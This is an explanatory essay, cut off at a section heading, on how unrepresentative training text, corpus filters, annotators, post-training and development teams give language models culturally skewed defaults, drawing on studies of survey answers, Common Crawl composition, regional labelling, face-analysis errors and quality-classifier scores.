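# How skewed training data and homogeneous development teams give AI systems biased views of the world

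## What a biased view of the world is, and where people shape a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its output about marriage, God, work or government is shaped by the people who wrote the text it learned from, those who decided which text to keep, those who rated its answers, and the company staff who made it into a product. None of these groups is representative of humanity. Researchers have studied for some years how far a model's answers lean towards the customs and values of these groups.

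The World Values Survey, which has questioned people in more than 100 countries since 1981, asks whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, put the item five times to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the American company Anthropic, and got a 10 every time. National averages in 90 countries run from 1.12 to 9.02. Some people do agree with the model, since a country cannot average 9.02 unless some of its respondents chose 10. But no country averages 10, and in the country with the lowest average, at least 88% of respondents chose 1. Claude's answer is far from typical, though that does not make it wrong, and many people would call it right.

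The 10 is Claude's *default* on this item, the answer a model gives when nothing in the prompt indicates who is asking or which perspective the user wants. Defaults depend somewhat on how the question is asked. Pourdavood instructed the model to pick the option that best represented its view. When he sent 55 survey items without that instruction, refusals rose from about 15% to 44%. Claude's answers hardly changed on the items it answered both with and without the instruction.

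A model's *worldview* is the pattern in what it knows, treats as normal and endorses across many questions, rather than in one answer. ("Endorses" describes the answers and implies nothing about an inner life.) *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) distinguishes a model's worldview from its persona, the character it adopts, such as the helpful assistant. The paper describes two hypothetical models with the same polite, harmless persona, one of which treats human nature as good and the other as selfish. If a user asks whether to give a second chance to someone who behaved unfairly, the first model may encourage forgiveness and the second may advise caution, a difference their shared persona would not explain.

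While worldview describes a model's outputs, *skew* describes what goes into the model. It is the difference between a group's share of the data, or of the people making decisions, and its share of a stated reference population. If one country's residents wrote 30% of the documents in a training collection but make up 5% of humanity, the skew is 25 percentage points. The skew that researchers mention most often favours *WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. The term comes from behavioural research, where such people long supplied most of the subjects, and they also wrote much of the text online. How much skew explains a model's worldview is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between stages of development.

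### Missing knowledge, unequal errors and one-sided defaults

People use "bias" for at least three different faults in a model, and evidence of one is often weak evidence of the others.

Sometimes a model lacks information about a place or a group, or fails to produce it. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Claude's replies in six languages. When the prompt called for emotional support, the German reply gave the name and telephone number of a national crisis line, but the replies in the other five languages, including French and Romanian, gave none. The comparison doesn't show whether Claude had never learned the other numbers or had learned them and left them out. An obvious next step would be to ask Claude for them directly.

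Unequal error rates are a different fault, in which a right answer exists but the system misses it more often for some people than for others. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) gives an example that predates language models. American punch-card voting systems confused less educated voters more than others, so those voters more often spoiled their ballots by skipping a contest or choosing two candidates for one post. More recently, a study reviewed in *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that ChatGPT performed well for Western, English-speaking, developed countries and poorly for countries of the Global South.

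Questions of value have no agreed set of correct answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply wishes the user strength from their faith, and another reminds them that healing takes time. Both replies are competent, but a model that always gives the second favors secular comfort over religious comfort, even though it makes no error. A devout user may notice this sooner than a secular one.

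Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that this one-sidedness can occur even when a model has the missing knowledge. They sampled replies to everyday prompts in sets of four and measured how many sets included at least one reply with traditional values. With ordinary sampling, 15% of sets did, averaged across models. When the prompt asked for four replies representing diverse values, 60% did. GPT-4o classified the replies, with 80–91% accuracy on replies that people had labelled. The models could therefore write traditional replies but rarely did so unless asked for diverse values. Adding more religious text to the training data might address the wrong problem.

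### The stages at which people choose

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people around a model into data workers, developers, users and people affected by others' use of it. Data workers and developers make nearly all the choices before release, roughly in the order below, though companies repeat the later stages many times.

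**Writing the sources.** *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it better predicts each next piece of text in a *corpus*, an enormous collection of documents. The model learns grammar, facts, and which opinions usually follow which questions. Most of the people who wrote these documents never agreed to take part or knew that they had. Their influence is easiest to see when the corpus is unusual. *More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) quotes an analysis by *The Economist* that included Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie's answers rate God as extremely important and describe the model as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain".

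Developers use a *quality filter*, which is a rule or a classifier, to choose which documents collected from the web stay in the corpus. Somebody has to decide what counts as quality, and Ziems and colleagues name filtering as one of the places where developers' values can unintentionally enter a model.

**Labelling.** *Annotators* label examples or choose between answers for training. Most used to be people, but many are now models. When the annotators are people, a project manager or client often decides which values the labels should reflect, as Ziems and colleagues point out. Human annotators also don't represent the world's population. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the usual sources of such data (crowdworkers, technology workers and university students) as crudely WEIRD.

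**Post-training.** A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, largely through two methods.

- *Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)* uses example answers. Annotators or developers write or select them, and the model learns to imitate them, including their tone and their assumptions about what a good answer contains.
- *Preference optimisation* uses comparisons. Annotators see several answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely and the rejected kind less likely.

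People cannot rate the millions of answers that a model produces during training, so developers often train a *reward model*, a second model that learns from the annotators' choices to score answers. Any leaning in those choices can then affect answers that no annotator saw. Meta used supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and a form of preference optimisation together for its Llama 3.1 models. The annotators' choices also depend on the candidate answers, which a model usually writes. If none of the replies to the grieving user mentions faith, even a devout annotator cannot choose one that does.

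Meta released versions of Llama 3.1 from before and after post-training, so outsiders can compare the two. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did so with a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and the post-trained version scored lower on three of the four scales. Such comparisons are probably the best available way to trace a trait to a stage of training, but outsiders can't make them when a company releases only the finished model.

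**Writing the behaviour specification.** A *behaviour specification* is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave, including its defaults. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the 2023 version consisted of short rules that drew on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. In January 2026 the company published a 79-page successor, whose primary author is the philosopher Amanda Askell. Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) describes the new document as explaining why Claude should behave in certain ways as well as what it should do. Since a model can check and revise its own answers against such a text during training, a few authors' wording can shape behaviour that would otherwise depend on thousands of annotators' choices.

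People shape a model when they choose its tests, because developers improve what they measure. Standard tests of mathematics, coding or safety don't measure whether a model leaves religion out of its advice, so *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) introduced a test that does. The researchers first asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect a religious element in answers to questions such as "Is it ok to lie to friends?" They then put 150 questions to 27 models. In every category, the models brought in religion less than the respondents expected.

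### Biased data or biased programmers?

People worried about whose assumptions end up in software long before language models existed. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds, and Friedman and colleagues illustrated them in a workshop report the same year. *Pre-existing* bias comes from attitudes and institutions that predate the system, as when designers unknowingly make software that suits boys better than girls. *Technical* bias arises in solving a design problem, for example when designers turn something qualitative into a number. *Emergent* bias appears only in use, after the users or their values have changed. The report's example is American educational software that rewards competitive play, used by pupils whose culture favours cooperation.

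All three kinds of bias apply fairly easily to language models. Prejudice in the training data is pre-existing bias. A reward model that combines many annotators' conflicting judgements into one score can introduce technical bias, and an assistant that a company tuned for Californian office workers may show emergent bias in Lagos. The definition fits less well in one respect, because Friedman and colleagues reserved the word "bias" for systems that discriminate both systematically and unfairly. By that standard, Claude's 10 on homosexuality is not a bias until someone argues that it wrongs somebody.

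The 1996 scheme put society's prejudices and a designer's personal prejudices under one heading, pre-existing bias. Later discussion treated them as rival explanations. On the "biased data" account, a model reproduces whatever its sources contain, so almost any team that trained on the same text would get much the same result, and the remedy is different data. On the "biased programmers" account, the builders' background shapes what they notice, test and count as finished, so a different team would build a different model from identical data, and the remedy is different staff. Friedman and colleagues had already recommended development teams with diverse backgrounds as a sensible design strategy, but they did not test whether it works.

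A model's output alone rarely shows whether a bias came from the training data or from the people who built the model. The blog Why Evolution Is True cited the finding that most models lean left and immediately concluded that progressives make them. A reader commented that the dominance of English in written text might account for much of the pattern. The survey scores fit both explanations, and would also fit a third, that the annotators' choices caused the pattern.

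Bano and Zowghi (2026) argue against choosing between data and developers as the source of bias, because people decide what data to collect and how to categorise it. In their review of reported AI incidents, almost half involved a diversity or inclusion issue, and they traced the harms both to training data that lacked diversity and to neglect during design, development and deployment. Their point about data is good, but a review of incidents cannot show what a different team would have built. Testing that requires varying the programmers and the data separately, as at least one experiment has done.

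### Skewed compared with whom?

Every claim of skew compares the training data with a population, and choosing a different population can turn over-representation into under-representation. In the invented example above, the country with 5% of humanity was over-represented by 25 points. If its residents also make up 30% of the model's users, the same data has no skew relative to users.

The same is true of real measurements. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three leading models ten personal dilemmas, such as arranged marriage and disagreeing with a manager, on behalf of users in ten countries. He compared the advice with World Values Survey answers from each user's country on a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist. The advice was 1.85 points more individualist than the survey answers for Nigeria and 0.43 points more collectivist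 than those for Japan. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because two other models did the scoring and agreed only moderately. Japan's place on the scale also depends on a few survey items about authority, gender roles, obedience, divorce and religion. Japanese respondents count as individualist partly because they accept divorce and report little religiosity, so with different items the advice for Japan might well not have appeared too collectivist.

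Choosing a reference population involves a view about whom a model ought to serve. A company might choose its users, but people who found the product alien may already have left, so a model could match the remaining users closely because of an earlier skew. A government would more likely choose its citizens. The test of religious content used American adults, although the same paper reports that 75–80% of the world's people identify with a religion.

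Comparing a model with humanity as a whole still requires a choice about how to count people. Pourdavood's range of national averages counts each of 90 countries equally, whatever its population, and the data contain no averages for India, the most populous country. National averages also hide disagreement within countries. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, they found substantial numbers in every country on each side of both value scales: traditional against secular, and survival against self-expression. A model that matched the average Indian or the average American would still be a poor match for many Indians and Americans. Better statistics can show the size of each mismatch, but deciding which matters most is a value judgement.

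## Whose text and images models learn from

For years, developers trained language models on much the same sources: Wikipedia, books, news, pages that Reddit users recommended, and general web pages copied by the nonprofit Common Crawl. Different people write each source, and sometimes another group chooses what to include. Companies seldom publish what is in their current training data, so most evidence comes from open corpora and somewhat older models.

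### The writers behind the main sources

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports only a little over 600,000 active users, meaning account holders who made at least one edit in the previous 30 days. Of these, 45% contribute to the English edition. Around 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, estimated that women made up about 15% of contributors, and that people living in Africa made up about 1.5% of editors, though the continent has some 17% of the world's population. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) describes the gender gap as persistent despite the foundation's efforts and adds that few editors come from rural areas. It also reports that the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often are seven US presidents, two major figures in Christianity, and Queen Victoria.

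The number of Wikipedia articles in a language is a poor guide to how much its speakers wrote. Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has more articles than any language except English, because the linguist Sverker Johansson built a program that generates them.

The books used to train models tend to be those that were easy to obtain. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned partly from 7,185 self-published novels. The books in The Pile, a later open corpus, apparently came from a file-sharing collection. The most common authors in that collection were American and British, especially writers of romance, mysteries and children's books.

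Reddit's influence was more indirect. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, so the users chose the text but wrote little of it. Gururangan and colleagues report that, as of 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% identified as liberal, compared with 19% as conservative.

OpenAI never released that corpus, so Gururangan and colleagues analysed OpenWebText, an open replica. 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and *The Guardian* supplied the most, at 1.5% each, and the rest of the top ten were also British, American or Canadian news and media sites. Professional journalists therefore wrote much of the corpus, and they are unrepresentative too. In 2018 racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff. OpenWebText is tiny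 by present standards, with fewer than eight million documents, and its make-up is mainly of historical interest.

Common Crawl is far bigger, with 2.14 billion pages in its August 2026 crawl alone. In crawls from 2024 and 2025, English was the main language of somewhat over 40% of pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts websites instead of pages and puts English at 49.5% in August 2026, with Spanish next at 6.0%. Nearly a fifth of the world's people speak English, but only about 5% speak it natively, so the size of the skew depends heavily on which group is used for comparison. Developers also filter Common Crawl before training on it, and some filters remove text in African American Language more often than other English.

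Some other languages are heavily underrepresented by any reasonable measure. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report on Common Crawl's official statistics, lists Gujarati at 0.0127% of pages in the August 2026 crawl. Gujarati has around 65 million native speakers, or 0.8% of the world's population, about sixty times its share of the pages.

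Some of the imbalance comes from how Common Crawl collects pages. At least at one stage, it set its crawler to request English content, so multilingual sites might well have returned their English versions. The organisation acknowledges that English is over-represented, and in December 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to submit web addresses for it to visit.

### Where in the world the text comes from

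Neither the language of a web page nor its address is a reliable guide to where it was written. People write English in Lagos, Delhi and Leeds, and many web addresses don't indicate a region. In Common Crawl's figures for 2026, European country domains account for 29.70% of pages, Asian ones for 8.89%, North American ones for 1.59% and African ones for 0.61%. The North American figure understates how much of the web North Americans wrote, because most American sites use .com, which belongs to no region. Together, .com and .net account for 44.95% of pages.

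The largest attempt to do better, *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, September 2026), tried to assign a region to all 30.9 billion documents in two open corpora derived from Common Crawl, FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages). Its program uses only each document's web address, not its text. It first looks for an explicit country setting, then checks a table of 1.3 million known address patterns, and finally falls back on clues such as a country ending (.fr, for example). It assigned a region to 25.6% of documents and left the rest blank.

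The published counts imply that about 84% of the documents are English, roughly double the English share of Common Crawl pages. Much of the difference is probably an artefact of how duplicates were removed. FineWeb was deduplicated only within each crawl, so an English page that stayed online for years can appear many times, while FineWeb-2 was deduplicated across crawls.

Al Ghussin and colleagues then divided the labelled text by 19 world regions and 14 cultural topics, such as norms, dialects and artefacts, which makes 266 cells. They also went through 277 benchmarks (standard tests) of cultural knowledge and behaviour to see which cells these cover. The main results were:

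- All 266 cells contain at least 50 documents, but the amount of text differs between regions by more than two orders of magnitude.
- No benchmark covers 56 of the cells (21%). The Caribbean lacks one for 11 of its 14 topics, Central America for 10, Central Asia for 7 and Middle Africa for 6.

A company could therefore make its model worse on Caribbean norms without any of these benchmarks registering the change.

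An earlier version of the analysis, which used only a sample of the English corpus, found no adequate text for the Caribbean on any topic. When the researchers added the rest, English text for the region grew 48-fold and the gaps closed. In the Caribbean, Oceania and Middle Africa, the main local languages other than English supply at most 5% of the labelled text, so the claim that the corpus covers these regions rests largely on English pages with local addresses. Some of those pages are surely by local people writing in their own English, but others may be aimed at tourists or investors, and the two can't be told apart by address.

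Coverage also looks worse when each language is broken down by country. Of the language-country pairs, 7.7% have neither enough text nor a benchmark. Chichewa in Malawi has 546 documents in all. About a third of the pairs get more than half their documents from a single website, and 83 get all of them from one. That site is typically a multilingual portal or full of machine-translated pages, so the text may not come from anyone who speaks the language, as with Cebuano on Wikipedia.

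To check the region labels, Al Ghussin and colleagues sampled 1,000 addresses at each confidence level and compared their labels with the server's country and the locale the page declares. Even the most confident labels matched the declared locale only 41.4% of the time and the server's country 21.9% of the time. In the low-confidence group, agreement with the declared locale fell to 9.6%. A mismatch doesn't always mean the label is wrong, since a page of Egyptian recipes may sit on a French server under a .com address. Because such a page has no single correct region, the labels' true error rate is unknown.

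The missing labels are also a problem because they are not missing at random. The largest language–region pair in the data is British English, with 1.33 billion documents. This probably reflects the popularity of .uk in Britain and .com in the United States rather than who writes English online.

The topic labels are even less reliable, matching a consensus of two human annotators in only 22.4% of cases. To test how much this matters, the researchers scrambled the topic labels at the observed error rate, 1,000 times under each of four sets of assumptions. Every cell stayed above 50 documents in every run. The finding that some text exists for every cell therefore holds despite the bad topic labels, although the test did not scramble the region labels and 50 documents is a very low threshold. Precise comparisons between regions deserve much less confidence.

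Another approach is to classify documents by their content. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *PROPELLA-1*, trained small language models to label text by several properties, including the countries it is relevant to, with a rule that a text's language alone is not enough to assign a country. This avoids the .com problem, but the labels don't show where a text's writer lives. A British guidebook to Jamaica, for example, is relevant to Jamaica. Writers' locations would be the most useful thing to know, but no method yet identifies them at scale.

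### How frequency becomes a default

Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences that begin "The bride wore", of which 80 continue with "white" and 20 with "red". (The numbers are invented.) A model must divide its probability between the two words, giving $q$ to "white" and $1-q$ to "red". Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce its *cross-entropy loss*, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. Here the loss is

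$$L(q) = -0.8 \ln q - 0.2 \ln (1-q)$$

| Probability the model gives to "white" | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.545 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.8/q = 0.2/(1-q)$, so the minimum is at $q = 0.8$. With any number of options, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. A model that assigns red dresses a probability near zero incurs a large loss each time one appears. Pretraining alone therefore pushes the model to preserve the minority's 20%.

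If the software always picks the most likely word, it writes "white" every time, and an 80/20 split in the data becomes 100/0 in the output. Developers can instead have it draw words at random according to their probabilities, which keeps the split at 80/20 over many answers. They can also choose a split in between by adjusting the *temperature*, $T$, a setting that raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $T = 0.5$ the split is about 94/6. Post-training can concentrate the probabilities further before the software picks a word.

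When a model always chooses the likeliest word, it adds to the skew already in its training text. Suppose half the brides in a population wear white and half wear red, but most of the text comes from places where brides wear white. White might then make up 80% of the mentions in the training text, and the model would answer "white" every time, even if nobody involved preferred white dresses.

The example leaves out an important feature of real models, which predict the next word from everything before it. After "At the wedding in Jaipur, the bride wore", the most common next word may well be "red". The arithmetic produces "white" every time only when the prompt contains no such cue, which is the default.

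### Rare facts and rare faces

A view that 20% of the text in a corpus supports is relatively common, but a model may fail to learn far rarer material at all.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. To test whether rare facts were simply harder for some other reason, the researchers also retrained a smaller model after deleting relevant documents. Its accuracy on the affected questions fell, which is fairly convincing evidence that having fewer documents causes more errors. Larger models did better at any given number of documents, and today's models surely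 know many facts that BLOOM missed, but a fact about Malawi still appears in fewer documents than an equivalent one about Britain. Adding text is a direct remedy for these gaps in knowledge, though not for one-sided defaults.

The best-known case of unequal errors comes from a 2018 study of face analysis by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. *Gender Shades* tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, while the worst of them misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The study also found that the people in two existing collections of test photographs were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so a program could score well on them while doing badly on darker faces. The companies kept their training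 photographs secret, and the study could not establish that skewed training data caused the errors, though this was the natural suspicion.

The gap was at least partly fixable. A follow-up audit in 2019 found that all three companies had released new versions and that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% of these women.

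Also in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms, which judge whether two photographs show the same person. Many of them wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such large gap between Asian and white faces. These companies probably trained on more Asian faces, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training data from that of the developers' backgrounds. Vendors have since replaced the software in all of these tests, so the results don't show how large the gaps are in 2026.

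Models that generate images learn from pictures paired with captions, often from the same web crawl. LAION-5B, an open dataset from 2022, contains 5.85 billion such pairs from Common Crawl, and around 40% of the captions are in English. If a generator depicts every bride in white, the fault is closer to the one in the wedding example than to the errors in *Gender Shades*, because the generator hasn't misclassified anyone's face.

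### Does a large enough corpus contain every perspective?

One might argue that skew stops mattering once a corpus is big enough, because if 30 billion documents include text from every region on every topic, the model has been trained on all sides.

All 266 cells in FineWeb-CLaR do contain text, and large models can describe a very wide range of customs and beliefs when asked, but they may not offer those views by default. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, yet when GPT-4o was asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange. It answered green only when the question specified pumpkins in Japan.

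One study tested seven models in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, using questions with one American and one local option. It compared the models' accuracy when a prompt in English named the user's country with their accuracy when only the language of the prompt hinted at it. Naming the country usually raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and by as much as 68. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 37 for the 8-billion one. Even one culturally specific word in the prompt, such as a local dish or currency, greatly narrowed the gap.

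Part of that gap may exist because models are worse at Bengali than at English. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates language ability from access to cultural knowledge by also asking questions unrelated to culture. Suppose a model scores 80% on general questions in English and 60% in the local language, but 60% and 55% on questions about local culture. Switching from English to the local language lowers its score by 20 points on general questions but only 5 on cultural ones, so the local language seems to improve access to local knowledge by 15 points. (These numbers are again invented, and the real analysis uses a more elaborate statistical model.) Across about 80 models and 13 locales, *The Masked Advantage* found an advantage of this kind in nearly all settings, although weaker command of the language often hid it. This is good evidence that models often have local knowledge, which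 supports the objection's premise, but it doesn't show that they will offer that knowledge without being asked.

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions that did not name a country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of replies included the American answer. The expected figure was 26%, the rate at which the correct local answer matches the American one. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date of the US Constitution.

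The 50% figure overstates how often users would be misinformed. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer but needlessly added the American one, while in 6.5% it gave only the American answer. Frequency in the training text is also only part of the cause, since models favoured American answers more after instruction tuning, a form of post-training, than after pretraining alone.

Among countries that share a language, those with more speakers were better represented. Replies in Spanish over-represented Mexico, Spain and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia and El Salvador. This roughly fits the frequency account if larger populations write more text, but the logarithm of population explained only 41% of the variation. Wealth and internet access presumably matter too.

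Scale alone does not seem to be enough to stop models from defaulting to American answers. When Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the questions with the country named, better models made fewer mistakes. Among models with more than 70% accuracy, however, the more accurate the model, the larger the share of its remaining mistakes that were the American answer.

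## How filters decide whose writing is kept

Common Crawl's statistics describe the web as its crawler found it, but developers run the crawl through several filters before training models on it. They often discard most of it, since much of it is repeated boilerplate, computer code, pornography or hate speech. Nobody can read billions of pages, so every filter relies on something easy to compute, such as a page's word count, its use of banned words or its resemblance to text the developers already trust. These measures can vary with who wrote the page, even if no developer intended that.

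### The main types of filter

Developers of an English corpus usually begin with a language identification program, which estimates how likely each page is to be in English, and drop the pages that score below a cutoff. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.99 for well-known corpora, although scores from different programs aren't directly comparable. These programs usually score a page as a whole, so an English page with a Chinese translation underneath may fall below the cutoff.

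Fixed rules then remove pages that don't look like ordinary prose. DeepMind wrote a widely reused set for Gopher, its 2021 language model. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of three to ten characters. More than 80% of the words must contain a letter, and the page must include at least two of eight common English words, such as "the" and "with". Further rules limit repetition, symbols, bullet points and lines that end in an ellipsis. These rules are probably mostly harmless, but they remove some legitimate pages, such as a photographer's portfolio with only 30 words of text. When Lucy and colleagues applied them to a large sample of websites, the word-count rule removed the most pages, about 20%.

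Toxicity filters are meant to remove harmful text. The simplest is a list of banned words. Google's researchers used one for their C4 corpus and excluded any page that contained a listed word. Other developers use a classifier trained on labelled examples to estimate how toxic a passage is.

Quality classifiers, which compare each page with trusted text, usually remove far more than toxicity filters do. Perplexity filters are similar and score a page by how well a small model trained on Wikipedia predicts its words.

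Outsiders often can't tell which of these filters a company used. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. Recent reports tended to describe the filtering of harmful text in very general terms, and some, including those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention it. Researchers have therefore mostly studied filters they could download or rebuild.

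### How a classifier scores a page

OpenAI described the quality filter for GPT-3, its 2020 model, in enough detail for Gururangan and colleagues to build a close copy. They took 240 million words as examples of good text, in equal parts from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. They took another 240 million words from Common Crawl as examples of ordinary text. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives a weight to each word and pair of words. The weight is generally positive for words more typical of the good text and negative for words more typical of the crawl.

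To score a page, the program adds up the weights of its words and converts the total, $z$, into a number between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{high quality}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

As an invented example, suppose every page starts at −1, and the weights are 1.5 for "election", 1.0 for "according to", −0.7 for "coffee" and −0.5 for "my". A news story that contains "election" and "according to" has a total of 1.5 and scores 0.82. A diary entry that contains "my" and "coffee" has a total of −2.2 and scores 0.10. The score measures how closely a page resembles the trusted sources, whose writers are far from representative of humanity, and not whether the page is true or well written. In a test of this narrow task, the rebuilt classifier correctly sorted 91.7% of the text.

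Developers still have to decide which pages to keep based on their scores. OpenAI sampled pages with odds that depended on the score, so some low-scoring pages were kept. Many later developers rank the pages and keep a top fraction, often 10%.

A strict cutoff can turn a small difference between two groups' average scores into a large difference in how much of their writing is kept. Suppose the scores of both groups' pages follow normal distributions with the same spread, but the second group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. This gap is modest, since a random page from the first group would outscore one from the second only 58% of the time. A cutoff that keeps the top 10% of the first group's pages is 1.28 standard deviations above that group's average. The same cutoff is 1.58 standard deviations above the second group's average, so only 5.7% of the second group's pages pass.

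| Share of the first group kept | Share of the second group kept | Second group's share of the result, if the groups began equal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.2% | 43% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 36% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 30% |

### Whose pages score well

To find out whose writing the GPT-3 filter would keep, Gururangan and colleagues needed one kind of text by people in many different places. They collected and scored 910,000 articles that student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools published between 2010 and 2019. An article about Nike's advertising campaign with the American footballer Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99, while an interview in which a graduating student advised younger pupils to drink lots of coffee and hand in their work scored 0.001.

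The researchers then compared average scores with local demographics for 968 of the schools. With the other factors held constant, a school's average score rose by about one percentage point with any of these differences:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more local adults with a college degree
- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students.

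These effects are modest, and together the demographic factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Public schools also scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which privilege alone doesn't explain. The factors overlap so much that it is hard to tell which ones matter. When the researchers added the Republican share of the 2016 vote, a higher share was associated with markedly lower scores, and the effects of home values and rural location were no longer statistically significant.

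Subject matter made a much bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Pieces that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. Differences in what students in different places write about, and how informally, may therefore explain some of the demographic pattern. Whatever the cause, a filter that removes chatty articles about school life removes more writing from the schools that publish more of them.

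The filter's scores mostly didn't track other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in score between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets, and an article claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks. They depended far more on the essay question: essays about advertising averaged 0.74, and essays about travelling in a tour group averaged 0.05. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and even lower than a collection of self-published fiction.

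Lucy and colleagues covered much more of the web than one country's school newspapers, collecting 10.3 million sites that had an "about" page. They used software to extract where the creators were and, for individuals, what they did. They then ran ten filters, six for quality and four for language, on another page from each site. For the filters that produce a score, they simulated two extremes, removing roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages or keeping only the highest-scoring tenth.

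The results for occupations depended heavily on the trusted text. If occupation made no difference, every figure in this table would be about 10%.

| Trusted text | Share of pages in the lowest tenth | Share of pages in the highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% |
| Reddit-linked pages only | Home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% | Game developers 43%, data scientists 35% |
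| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Quilters 25%, crafters 24% | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% |
| Wikipedia only | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% | Sopranos 33%, conductors 32% |

A "quality" classifier thus works largely as a topic filter, favouring the topics that the writers of the trusted text cared about. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower on all the classifiers. But nearly every filter favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and many of those removed were probably shop listings that few people would miss.

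Location affected the language filters most. One widely used program, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a check for English. The Gopher rules produced a smaller gap, removing 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of this, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were about industrial equipment, a topic that scores badly everywhere. But when Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length, Asian pages still had the lowest scores on all four language filters. The programs sometimes mistook the names of local people, places and products for another language, and some pages did mix English with Chinese or another language. An English corpus is therefore more likely to leave out an Asian company that publishes in English for foreign customers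 and adds a translation for local ones. Once the researchers set aside China, they found no relation between a country's filter scores and its gross domestic product, so poverty doesn't seem to explain the difference.

### Banned words, women and dialect

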